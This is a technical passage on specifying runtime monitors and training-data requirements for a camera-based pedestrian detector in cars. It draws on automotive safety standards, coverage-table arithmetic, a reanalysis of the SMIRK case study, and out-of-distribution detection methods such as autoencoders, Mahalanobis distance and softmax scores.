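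*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a third definition. It builds on guidance from the European aviation safety agency EASA, which distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. An input is in scope if this internal representation contains the features that the network's final stage has been shown to rely on. The pedestrian detector might, for example, report a person because it has recognised a zebra crossing, when somebody happens to be standing there. Guérin and colleagues would count this output as correct, but under the newer definition a monitor should discard it. If a contract uses only the term "out-of-model-scope", either definition could apply, so it is safer to write "model error" and define it.

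The dispute is partly about whether a target is used to test the monitor or to run it while driving. Guérin's definition requires the true answer, which is available in a labelled test set but not in a moving car. Model error is therefore the right measure when engineers test the monitor, but on the road the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also matters in its own right for a safety argument, because nobody has tested how the network behaves on inputs unlike any in the data. The example car's list needs both targets, with separate tests for each.

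### What happens when three monitors work together

The runway experiment also shows roughly how well simple monitors do against these targets. Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO network and tested it on 2,212 ordinary images, of which it got 20.2% wrong. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. One monitor checked the aircraft's position against the ODD. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy with those of the training images, and a third looked for unusual patterns in the network's last layer before the output. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

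| Monitor | Wrong and rejected (share of all images) | Right but rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

On ordinary images, the ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor were hardly better than chance at finding errors, because about 20% of the images rejected by a random monitor would also be ones the component got wrong. Each may still have detected its own target well. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, and the numbers of errors they catch separately do nearly add up to the number they catch together, but this would also be true of monitors that rejected images at random. Together, the three monitors missed half of the errors and rejected almost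 two fifths of the images the component got right. They conclude that such availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

The results were different when the researchers added light random noise to the images. The network got 31.9% of the noisy images wrong, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. The carmaker may want this if such noise means that the camera is failing, but if the noise occurs every evening, the car would have almost no emergency braking after dark.

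### How much safety the monitor should carry

Once the targets are written down, the carmaker has to decide how much of the safety requirement the monitor must meet. One option is to assign all of it to a simple monitor, as *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) does with its own monitor, FAME. The network may fail without any outward sign, but engineers can verify the monitor, which detects the failure and triggers the safe state.

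This argument uses ASIL decomposition, a rule in ISO 26262 that lets engineers meet one demanding safety requirement with two redundant elements, each of which may then have a lower grade. In the extreme case, one element keeps the full grade and the other has none. The elements must be independent and diverse (*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, 2026).

This is attractive to a carmaker because its engineers can read the monitor's code and test every branch, even if the supplier keeps the network secret. The supplier can also retrain the network without redoing the whole safety argument, as long as the monitor would catch the new version's errors.

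One of the interviewees holds the opposing position, that the network and the monitor should share the requirement. The main reason is that a perception monitor can hardly be both simple and complete. A simple timer can fully handle the detection of late results. But to detect that the network has missed a man on an ordinary lit street, a monitor must either recognise pedestrians itself or predict when the network will fail. Both usually require another learned component with its own data requirements and errors, so the monitor is no longer the simple one that the first argument relied on.

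The arithmetic makes the difference concrete. Let *p* be the share of pedestrians the network misses and *c* the share of those misses that the monitor catches. The share that neither of them catches is

*r* = *p* × (1 − *c*).

If the network misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, 1 in 1,000 pedestrians goes undetected. If the carmaker takes no credit for the network in the safety argument, it must assume the network might miss every pedestrian, and the monitor alone would have to catch 99.9% of them to reach the same rate. Taking credit for the network makes the monitor's task far easier, but the carmaker must then provide evidence for the network's 99% as well as the monitor's 90%.

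It must also show that the network and the monitor do not fail on the same inputs. If they do, and the monitor catches only 50% of the network's misses instead of 90%, 1 in 200 pedestrians goes undetected, five times as many as before. This could happen if the monitor catches 90% of the misses on lit streets but only 10% on unlit ones, and half of the network's misses happen on unlit streets. In a test drawn mainly from lit streets, the monitor would still catch close to 90%. Engineers therefore have to measure *c* on misses that this network makes, in the proportions in which they occur on the road.

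Shared training data is one cause of common failure. If the team trains the monitor on the same images as the network, both lack examples of whatever the images omit, such as unlit streets, and both learn from the same wrong labels. Buying the monitor from another company does not help if both companies train on the same images. A shared camera is another cause, and so is a monitor that reads the network's internal values, because whatever disturbs the network may disturb those values too.

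A single catch rate can't describe a monitor like the model-error monitor in the runway experiment, which reads the network's inner values. On ordinary images, it caught about 20% of the network's errors. Under the strongest random noise, the network got 81.6% of the images wrong, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors. On images made extremely bright, it caught 34% of the errors.

How much a design should rely on the monitor seems to depend on what the monitor must detect. A conventional monitor can meet the requirement by itself for a blocked lens, a late result, or a departure from the ODD that the car can measure. For model errors on familiar input, no available evidence supports relying on the monitor alone, and most of the safety has to come from a better network.

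### What the four standards require

Five of the interviewees in 2022 complained that standards gave them little help. ISO 26262 already existed. ISO 21448 appeared as a full standard that same year, and ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 came later. (PAS stands for publicly available specification and TS for technical specification, both of which ISO can issue before a subject is ready for a full international standard.)

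| Standard | Subject | What it means for the monitor | What it means for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in hardware and software | An independent mechanism that detects faults and leads to a safe state | No requirement that training data be representative |
| ISO 21448, or SOTIF (2022) | Hazards without a fault, from the limits of a function or foreseeable misuse | One possible measure to bring the remaining risk below an accepted limit | Conditions that trigger failures can guide collection |
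| ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | AI in series-production road vehicles | Requirements that support safety in operation, and measures against remaining AI errors | A dataset life cycle, a safety analysis of the dataset, and links from data requirements to safety requirements |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Automated driving at SAE Levels 3 and 4 | Support for a system that must itself recognise when it can no longer drive safely | Not its main subject |

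A processor crash in the example car is a fault under ISO 26262. If the processor, the code and the camera all work as designed but the network still fails to detect a person, the case falls under ISO 21448, also known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). ISO/TS 5083 does not cover the example car, because a driver supervises it.

Abbaspour and colleagues show why an ASIL grade is a poor guide to whether a component needs a monitor. In their example, the software wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the driver accepts the offer to let go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, they rate the event as severe (S2 on a scale to S3), rare (E2 on a scale to E4) and normally controllable (C2 on a scale to C3), a combination that gives no ASIL grade. Under ISO 21448, the team must still assess the remaining risk because the severity and controllability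 ratings are both above zero. They assume this risk is too high and derive monitoring requirements for the component, which would have had none under ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to what the interviewees wanted. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists training data coverage and runtime monitoring of AI behaviour as parts of the standard's life cycle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists the standard's binding requirements and applies many of them to a stop-sign detector. Teams must trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. They must also report any part of the input space where the network does not meet its requirements, and they can use these reports to choose what the monitor should detect. In Hawkins's example, the network meets its accuracy requirement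 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale, so thicker haze is a known weakness that a monitor could detect.

The example also shows how a team can derive a data requirement from a vehicle safety target. Hawkins starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the network detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 m. That requirement becomes a minimum accuracy score, which the network must reach across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The training data must then contain every viable combination of these levels. An interviewee who wanted to know how much of the data should show rain could at least use this method.

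The method soon requires a large number of images. The levels in the example allow up to 1,728 combinations. The image collection holds about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, so it can't contain every combination for every sign unless many combinations are not viable. It also has no images of heavy rain, so Hawkins adds synthetic ones.

The example covers monitors in much less detail. Software in front of the network may reject images that are too dark or noisy, and the rejection could trigger a safe state, but none of the ten numbered requirements covers this check. Hawkins says that his example leaves out parts of ISO/PAS 8800, so the document itself may not have this gap. However, the contents page of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), suggests a similar imbalance. Of the document's 172 pages, about six cover the safety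 analysis of datasets and about one covers metrics and threshold design.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) turns the dataset properties named in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a network that estimates a battery's charge. It first decides which parts of the system remain under ISO 26262, and it leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. The example car has a camera, so it needs all three standards.

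The Qualcomm team's paper on hands-off driving specifies monitors in the most detail, listing nine requirements for software that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. The software must compute a confidence score at least five times a second and request a safe state within 100 ms if the score falls below 0.80. It must also classify correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, ten hours produce 180,000 classifications, so the 99% limit would permit 1,800 errors where the other permits one. One of the limits is therefore redundant, and a supplier would need to know which one to meet. The paper presents the list as a proof of concept, and the team chose the numbers itself.

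ISO/PAS 8800 leaves such choices open. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes it as fixing what teams must achieve but not how they can verify and quantify it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more serious criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, which has not happened for Level 3 systems. One interviewee had similarly complained that ISO 26262 lacks acceptable failure rates for software. The newer documents prescribe a process that answers much of the complaint about data, but they mostly do not supply the numbers a monitor must meet.

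According to Hawkins's list, ISO/PAS 8800 requires measures that make the AI component meet its safety requirements, further measures that reduce the risk from its remaining errors, and an argument that the combination works. A carmaker that relied on the monitor alone would struggle to meet the first requirement. For the example car, the carmaker would have to write down both the network's 1 in 100 figure and the monitor's 90%, and test the monitor on the pedestrians that this network misses.

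## Deriving monitor conditions from training-data requirements

The carmaker's figures for the network and the monitor hold only in the conditions in which engineers measured them, so the monitor's specification has to name those conditions. The training-data requirements are a natural starting point because they already list light, weather, distances and kinds of pedestrian. Heyn and colleagues suggest that these requirements can help specify a monitor. But they describe the data the team wanted. The team may have collected different data, and the network may not have learned everything in it.

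### Four sets of conditions

Four sets of conditions are easy to confuse, and they differ in the example car. The promised ODD is the set of conditions in which the carmaker says the function works. The required data cover the conditions listed in the data specification, and the collected data cover the conditions in the images used to train the network. The working range is the set of conditions in which the trained network meets its requirements.

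| Gap | Case in the example car | Monitor is tied to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised but not required | The ODD includes rain at night, but the data specification lists only "rain" and "night" | Promised ODD | It accepts wet nights, for which nobody requested images |
| Required but not collected | The specification asks for unlit streets, but every night image shows street lamps | Required data | It accepts unlit streets |
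| Collected but outside the working range | The data include adults in dark clothes 50 m away, but the network misses many of them | Collected data | It accepts scenes in which the network often fails |
| In the working range but not collected | The data contain hardly any scooters, but the network detects children on them | Collected data | It raises a false alarm |
| Collected but not promised | The data include motorway images from an earlier project | Collected data | It accepts a motorway, where nobody has assessed the function |

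Let *P* be the promised ODD, *W* the working range and *M* the conditions a monitor accepts. Conditions in *M* but outside *W* are dangerous, because the network fails there and the monitor raises no alarm. Conditions in both *P* and *W* but outside *M* reduce availability, because braking is unavailable when it could have been provided. An ideal monitor would accept exactly the overlap of *P* and *W*. However, nobody has a complete description of *W*. Engineers can only sample it in tests, and a car can leave it without any visible fault. In a doctoral thesis on camera-based pedestrian detection, Feifel (2025) warns that changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose weaknesses in its network.

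These gaps can be large. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) wrote 14 data requirements for an automated car approaching a crossing and checked a public dataset, JAAD, against them. They derived the requirements from the vehicle's task. At 60 km/h the car needs about 50 m to stop comfortably, so the detector must identify pedestrians from that distance, and the data must include pedestrians that far away. In most JAAD images the pedestrians are much closer.

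The ODD in this study was UK roads in daylight and variable weather, including fog. JAAD has no footage of fog or of people running. Its videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they show no pelican crossings, a British type of crossing with traffic signals. Gauerhof and colleagues also looked for umbrellas and waterproof jackets, which seemed important in the British climate, and found none. They concluded that JAAD did not satisfy their requirements.

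Results from the network trained on JAAD show that even conditions in the training data can lie outside the working range. For unobstructed pedestrians, the log-average miss rate, which summarises the share of pedestrians missed across different false-detection rates, was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall in the image but 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. A monitor that only checked whether the training data contained small pedestrians would accept both sizes. In images with snow, the rate for the small pedestrians was 39%, lower than in the data as a whole. An alarm for snow would therefore have disabled the function in conditions that were no harder for this network, although this finding covers only snow lying on the ground because the data contained no falling snow.

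A team can close a gap by collecting more images, improving the network or promising a narrower ODD. Some practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed let the available data determine the ODD. This is honest if the carmaker also tells the driver about the limits and adjusts the monitor to match them. If the team excludes unlit streets, for example, the carmaker can no longer promise "city streets, day and night".

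### From a brightness limit to a brightness check

A monitor condition is easiest to derive when the data requirement sets a limit on something the car can measure. Suppose the data specification requires every training image to have an average brightness of at least 40, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), because people are too hard to make out in darker images. If the team follows the requirement, the training data contains no images below 40. The monitor can then compute the average brightness of each camera frame and raise an alarm when it falls below 40.

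Borg and colleagues had already built part of such a monitor for SMIRK, in automated data tests whose calculations could also run in a car. The tests compared the colours and pixel intensities of new images with those of known good images, partly to find images that were too dark.

The monitor would have to run at the same point in the processing. Hawkins describes software that evens out light levels before an image reaches the network. If the example car measured brightness after this step, a dark street and a bright one could have nearly the same average, and the monitor might never raise an alarm.

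An average can also hide a dark area. Suppose headlights and a shop window fill a quarter of the frame with a brightness of 200, and the rest has a brightness of 10. The average is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 10 = 57.5. The frame passes, although a pedestrian in the dark part may be invisible. Measuring the road area alone, both in the training images and in the car, would be better.

Even then, the limit of 40 only marks where the data end. If the data contain just a dozen images between 40 and 50, the network may work poorly throughout that band. The team has to test the network at different brightness levels and raise the monitor's limit if necessary.

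Other data requirements are harder to turn into checks. The first column of the next table is based partly on the requirements for SMIRK and for the car at the crossing.

| Training-data requirement | What the car can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The road area has an average brightness of at least 40 | The same average in each frame | How well the network works just above 40 |
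| The camera position matches that in the car | Whether the camera has shifted since calibration | How far it can shift before detection suffers |
| The images include rain up to a moderate level | The rain sensor or wiper speed | Whether its reading matches what annotators called moderate |
| Pedestrians appear at every distance from 10 to 100 m | The distance of each pedestrian the network reports | The distance of those it misses |
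| Pedestrians wear summer and winter clothes | Nothing directly | Whether a detector of out-of-distribution inputs would notice unfamiliar clothes |

The requirements on distance and clothing describe the pedestrian, whom an annotator can see in a training image. In the car, a monitor can't check the distance of someone the network has missed, so its specification must allow for a pedestrian at any distance in the ODD.

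### Rain at night

Checking one condition at a time can fail even when every measurement is correct. Suppose 20% of the training images show night and 20% show rain. All the rain may have fallen by day. If the two shares are *a* and *b*, the share of images with both can be anything from

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) to min(*a*, *b*),

which here means anything from none to 20%.

The monitor has to check whether the training data cover the current combination of light and weather. If it checks each separately, it will accept a rainy night even when the data include night scenes and rainy scenes but no rain at night. Wet asphalt reflects lamps and headlights, so a rainy night looks different from both a dry night and a rainy day.

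A coverage table shows such gaps. For the example car, the team might distinguish four light levels, four kinds of weather, three pedestrian sizes and five distances, which gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 cells. The next table shows only light and weather for a hypothetical collection of 100,000 labelled pedestrians, so each entry combines 15 cells, one for every pairing of size and distance.

| | Dry | Rain | Snow | Fog | Total |
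|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 70,000 |
| Dusk | 5,500 | 4,000 | 400 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Night, street lamps | 19,500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Night, no lamps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75,000 | 20,000 | 3,900 | 1,100 | 100,000 |

Six of the 16 combinations of light and weather are empty, even though the totals for night and rain are both a reasonable 20%, so at least 90 of the 240 cells are empty. The team can remove any cells that are not viable if it explains why, but a wet, unlit street is clearly viable in a city.

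It is harder to decide when a cell contains enough data. For test data, the team can calculate how much it needs. If a network misses a share *p* of pedestrians, the probability that it detects all *n* independent pedestrians in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A network that misses 1% therefore has a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of detecting all 300 pedestrians in a test, and a network that misses more has a smaller chance. So 300 independent test pedestrians without a miss support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the miss rate is below about 1%. If the network misses one, the team needs 473 pedestrians to support the same claim. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss.

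The pedestrians must be independent examples from the conditions the cell describes. At 30 frames a second, the example car records 300 frames of one person in ten seconds, but most are nearly identical, so together they count as close to one sample. Borg and colleagues dealt with a related problem when splitting their development data into training and validation images by keeping all frames from one video sequence in the same set.

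To test every cell of the example car's table this way, the team needs 240 × 300 = 72,000 independent pedestrians in addition to the training data. If it sets aside 20% of the collection for testing, as Hawkins did with images of each class of traffic sign, and sizes and distances are evenly spread, dry daylight has 10,000 test pedestrians, or about 667 in each of its 15 cells. Dry nights with street lamps have 260 per cell, and dusk with fog has between one and two. Only the 15 dry daylight cells reach 300, even if every pedestrian is an independent example.

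If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in all 240 cells, about 12 would still pass by luck. A team that searches the table for passing cells will find some, so it should decide in advance which cells the function needs.

The monitor can then use the results as a lookup table. The car can estimate light and weather, but not the size or distance of a pedestrian it might fail to detect, so the monitor should accept a combination of light and weather only if all 15 cells for that combination have passed. With the collection above, only dry daylight could qualify. The carmaker can collect more data, combine cells that it can show are similar, or let the monitor raise an alarm in most other conditions. It could also accept weaker evidence for rare cells if it states this in the safety argument.

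Testing pairs of conditions instead of all combinations requires far fewer scenarios. The example car would need at least 20, because five distances and four light levels already make 20 pairs. These scenarios would include rain at night, but perhaps only with a large adult at 10 m.

Borg and colleagues used this method for SMIRK's system tests. Their six variables allowed 2,430 combinations. They reduced these to 25 scenarios, which they described as covering every pair of values. Twenty-five scenarios can't do this, because six pedestrian appearances and five crossing angles already make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. In their list, for example, only the woman in business clothes moves straight towards the car. Teams should count the pairs themselves even when a tool generates the scenarios.

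### Measures of variety

A coverage table also partly meets the interviewees' request for a measure of variety. One of them suggested entropy, but that reduces the table to a single number, which barely changes when a cell is empty. If 20% of images show night and 20% show rain, the entropy of the combinations is 1.44 bits when the two conditions occur independently and 1.37 bits when no image shows both. Few readers of a data report would conclude from that difference that rain at night was missing entirely. A list of empty and thin cells is longer but much more useful for specifying a monitor.

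A team that counts its data still has to decide how much of each kind it wants. Borg and colleagues modelled SMIRK's pedestrians roughly on those killed in Swedish traffic, then increased the share of women for fairness, which gave 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children. People aged 19 and under make up 12% of Swedish pedestrian deaths but 27% of all pedestrian accidents, so a team concerned with injuries as well as deaths might want twice as many children.

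Hawkins required equal numbers of images of every traffic sign. Signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the team in his example merged them into one class. This made the class sizes equal but added no images of the rare signs. A monitor derived from the merged class would treat all wildlife signs as equally well covered.

Training data has no equivalent of the 300-sample rule, because the number of images a network needs depends on the network and the difficulty of the condition. The completeness criterion therefore has to be based on test results. The team collects images for a cell, trains the network, tests it on independent examples, and collects more images if the network fails.

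### SMIRK from its requirements to its results

SMIRK is a useful example because Borg and colleagues published every step from safety requirement to test result. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues took the "if" to require identifying every pedestrian in a valid scenario once a collision is less than 4 seconds away, and the "only if" to require rejecting unfamiliar input. They then set numerical limits on misses, false detections, position errors and speed.

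The data specification has 20 requirements, grouped by whether they make the data relevant, complete, balanced or accurate. Borg and colleagues adapted most of them from Gauerhof and colleagues. For example, no image may contain more than one pedestrian, and a labelled box may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The images must show all types of pedestrian in the ODD, including children and male road workers.

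To produce the data, the team placed eight human figures in a simulator and ran 616 scenarios with each. The figures crossed the road at seven angles or walked along it, at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s. In another 100 scenarios, spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossed the road as objects for which the car should not brake. This leaves small gaps, since none of the listed scenarios has the stationary pedestrian that the specification requires, and the top speed of 4 m/s (14.4 km/h) is just short of the required 15 km/h.

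Splitting the data created a larger gap. To test SMIRK on people it had not seen, Borg and colleagues used only three figures, two men and a woman, for development and reserved the children's figure, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final verification. This makes the test of the network stricter, but it also means that the training images contain no children, even though children make up 12.5% of the whole collection.

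The monitor's autoencoder was trained on images of the same three adults. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube on the road changed too little of the image to stand out. They then gave it only the area around each detected object, stretched to a standard shape, which worked better for rejecting cubes. They don't report how well this version detects nightfall or fog, so a team that needs to detect those conditions and also reject objects like the cubes may need two monitors.

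On the verification data, SMIRK produced these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

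Without the monitor, the network produced more false detections than SMIRK's requirements allow. With it, SMIRK met that limit and rejected every cube and pyramid. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, their requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while their results compare the 2.3% measured with the monitor to a limit of 3%. SMIRK therefore exceeds the 1% limit when it uses the monitor, although it meets that limit without it.

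The monitor had seemed almost free in earlier tests. On the developers' internal test data, it removed 431 false detections within 80 m and only 20 correct ones. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, all of them within 50 m. Missed pedestrians at that distance rose from 165 to 2,927. (One of the paper's results tables gives 2,972, but only 2,927 fits the other figures.)

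Most of the difference comes from one human figure, the construction worker. The results are given separately for men, women and children, and the verification data contain only one figure of each kind. Of the 2,762 correct detections that the monitor rejected, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. None of the three appeared in the training data, so being new to the monitor does not seem to be enough to cause the problem. The construction worker probably looks less like the three adults in the training data than the other two figures do.

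SMIRK's ODD includes road workers, and the network detected the construction worker in all but 54 of about 67,600 images. The monitor still rejected the worker because it was based on the training images instead of the ODD or the network's working range. Borg and colleagues discuss partly visible pedestrians and distant children as weaknesses, but not the construction worker.

The system tests did not reveal the problem either. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, although it hit the pedestrian in two that began with the car only 15 and 20 m away. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, too few to find an error that affected fewer than 4% of the images in which the network had detected him.

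The synthetic data limit these results further. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scene hardly changes, and objects appear only if they are scripted. Training images from real roads include animals, posters, bins and shadows in the background. The only negative examples in SMIRK's training data were empty scenes and cylinders, and the cylinders made up just 0.23% of the development images. Borg and colleagues found that the network needed the cylinders to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes, and they say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question. The monitor's success with cubes and pyramids is therefore little evidence of how it would handle a poster of a person at a bus stop.

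The simulator also supplied perfect labels, so SMIRK can't show what happens when annotators make mistakes. In the radar tests, all pedestrians shared one radar signature and all simple shapes another, which may have made the objects easier to handle than on a real road.

### What a monitor inherits from the data

A monitor can inherit errors as well as gaps from real images. Suppose the example car's collection includes 1,000 foggy images in which annotators overlooked most of the pedestrians. Gauerhof and colleagues warn that unlabelled pedestrians in training images can lead the network to miss people. Here, the network may learn to treat a faint grey figure in fog as background. A monitor trained on the same images learns to treat fog as familiar, so it accepts the frame when the network misses a pedestrian in fog.

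An autoencoder doesn't use the labels, so training the monitor doesn't reveal that they are wrong. Guérin and colleagues slightly improved another monitor in their experiments by leaving out training images that the network misclassifies. That wouldn't solve this problem, because when the network reports no pedestrian and the faulty label doesn't include one either, the image counts as correct. Someone has to check what a sample of the foggy images actually shows, without relying on the existing labels.

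Labelling errors can also make test results overstate the network's performance. Gauerhof and colleagues give the example of a labelled box that leaves out a pedestrian's arm. The network's position error is measured from that box, so the measured error may be within the permitted 50 cm when the true error is larger. Engineers who use the test to find the working range would then set the monitor's boundary too wide.

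Simple monitor rules can also reproduce gaps in the training data. *PCICF* (2025), which proposes a way to classify pedestrian crossings, mentions a case connected with ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. An engineer might take the highest pedestrian speed in the data, say 15 km/h, and write a plausibility rule that rejects anything faster. If the rule's alarm blocks braking, the system will not brake for a skateboarder above that speed, even when the network has detected them correctly.

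A monitor can be unreliable even inside the ODD if its training data contains too few images of some kinds. Borg and colleagues' autoencoder performed poorly at distances below 10 m, where it confused cylinders with pedestrians, and they attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images.

Data from earlier projects can influence a network even if no coverage table includes it. In Hawkins's example, developers take a network from an autonomous truck and train it further on traffic signs, which saves time and computing power. The network may retain something from the truck's images, but the new data specification doesn't describe them. A supplier that reuses a network this way should also document the earlier data, because otherwise the carmaker can't tell which gaps and labelling errors that data contained.

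Synthetic images added to fill a gap raise a similar concern. The team in Hawkins's example used AI to generate extra images of heavy rain and checked random samples for accuracy. A monitor trained on the enlarged collection will treat generated rain as familiar. Only tests on real images can show whether the monitor also accepts real heavy rain and, separately, whether the network works in it.

Independent test data are the best protection against inherited gaps and errors. In Hawkins's example, people who had no part in developing the network assemble the verification data. They add images at the extremes of each condition and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. For the example car, such a team could record pedestrians on unlit streets and wet nights, label the recordings without seeing the network's output, and run the network and the monitor on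 them. If the network misses pedestrians in these recordings and the monitor raises no alert, the specification needs an explicit check for that combination of light and weather.

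## Choosing a detection method

A monitor can check for rain at night using only a light reading, a rain sensor and the coverage table. No sensor measures whether an object is unfamiliar or a pedestrian has been missed, so engineers have to infer this from the image, the network's internal values or the sequence of outputs. The methods a carmaker can use depend on what it needs to detect and what its supplier provides. Some methods need only camera images, while others need the training data or access to the network's internals.

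### Methods that use only images

The simplest method extends the brightness check to other properties of each frame, such as contrast, sharpness and noise. It stores only the limits found in the training images and needs no access to the network. It can detect a covered lens, a failing camera or a scene that is too dark, but it won't detect a child on a scooter, because the child hardly changes the brightness or sharpness of a street scene.

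An autoencoder like SMIRK's retains more information about the training data, because it becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of image it has often seen. The carmaker needs the training images but not the supplier's network. However, the difference between a frame and its rebuilt copy measures how hard the frame is to rebuild, which is a poor guide to whether the network will fail. SMIRK's autoencoder rejected a construction worker whom the network had detected. Conversely, an autoencoder may rebuild a foggy frame well because the frame contains little detail, even if the training data contain no fog.

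Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, argue that autoencoders trained on limited datasets typically fail to capture enough of a complex scene. They instead use a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. It turns each frame into a feature vector, a list of numbers in which similar scenes lie close together. The monitor computes these vectors for the perception network's training images, stores a summary of them and scores how well each new frame fits that summary. It does not need access to the perception network itself, so it suits a carmaker whose supplier keeps the network secret.

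Some foundation models also connect images with text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes work by Greer and Trivedi in which engineers specify the scenes of interest in words, such as clear, bright and open roads, and the monitor compares camera images with the description. This could help when an ODD exists only as text, but someone still has to test whether the images the model matches to "moderate rain" fit the carmaker's definition.

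### Distance and density in feature space

The fastest way to summarise the training vectors in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues is to store only their average and measure the angle between it and the new frame's vector. They also tested the average similarity to every training image, which takes much longer to compute. If all vectors have length one, the two scores differ only by a constant factor, so they rank frames identically.

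An average suits data that form a single cluster. If the example car's training images show only bright days and lit nights, the average lies between the two, and a dusk frame could score as more typical than any training image.

The Mahalanobis distance also takes the shape of the cluster into account. For a feature vector *z*, it is

*d*(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)],

where *μ* is the average of the training vectors and *S* their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

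Suppose a network has just two features, and in training images of pedestrians both average 5 and have a variance of 1. They usually rise together, with a covariance of 0.8. If *u* and *v* are a new frame's deviations from the two averages, the formula becomes

*d*² = (*u*² − 1.6*uv* + *v*²) / 0.36.

| | Frame A | Frame B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (7, 7) | (7, 3) |
| Deviations *u*, *v* | 2, 2 | 2, −2 |
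| Ordinary distance from the average | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| *d*² | 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4 | 14.4 / 0.36 = 40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Frames A and B are at the same Euclidean distance from the average, but B's Mahalanobis distance is three times A's because its features differ from the average in opposite directions, which rarely happens in the training data. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would accept A and raise an alarm for B.

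Engineers can compute a separate average and covariance for each class, or describe the data with several overlapping clusters, known as a Gaussian mixture. A mixture could have one cluster for day and another for night, so that inputs falling between them would count as unusual. Keser and colleagues also tested a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the data, and a normalising flow. The flow learns a reversible transformation of the data into a standard bell-shaped distribution, which lets the monitor calculate how dense the training data are at any point. Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the data, but they store the training vectors and search them for every frame.

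What a monitor can detect depends partly on where its features come from. Features from the perception network's layers may show that the network is processing a familiar scene in an unusual way, but obtaining them requires the supplier's cooperation. Features from a separate foundation model can show only that the scene is unusual. If the supplier retrains the perception network and it gets worse at detecting people in dark clothes, a monitor that uses the foundation model's features will raise the same alarms as before.

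### Scores, activations and ensembles

Confidence scores need the least preparation because the network already computes them. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Hendrycks and Gimpel used the score from softmax, the network's last step, both to predict wrong classifications and to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Later researchers have used this method as a baseline.

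Softmax discards information, since it depends only on the differences between the raw class scores. Suppose a network gives "pedestrian" a raw score of 10 and "background" a raw score of 2. The softmax confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97%. With raw scores of 3 and −5, the confidence is also 99.97%, although the network responded much more weakly. The energy score keeps this difference. It is

*E* = −log(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + …),
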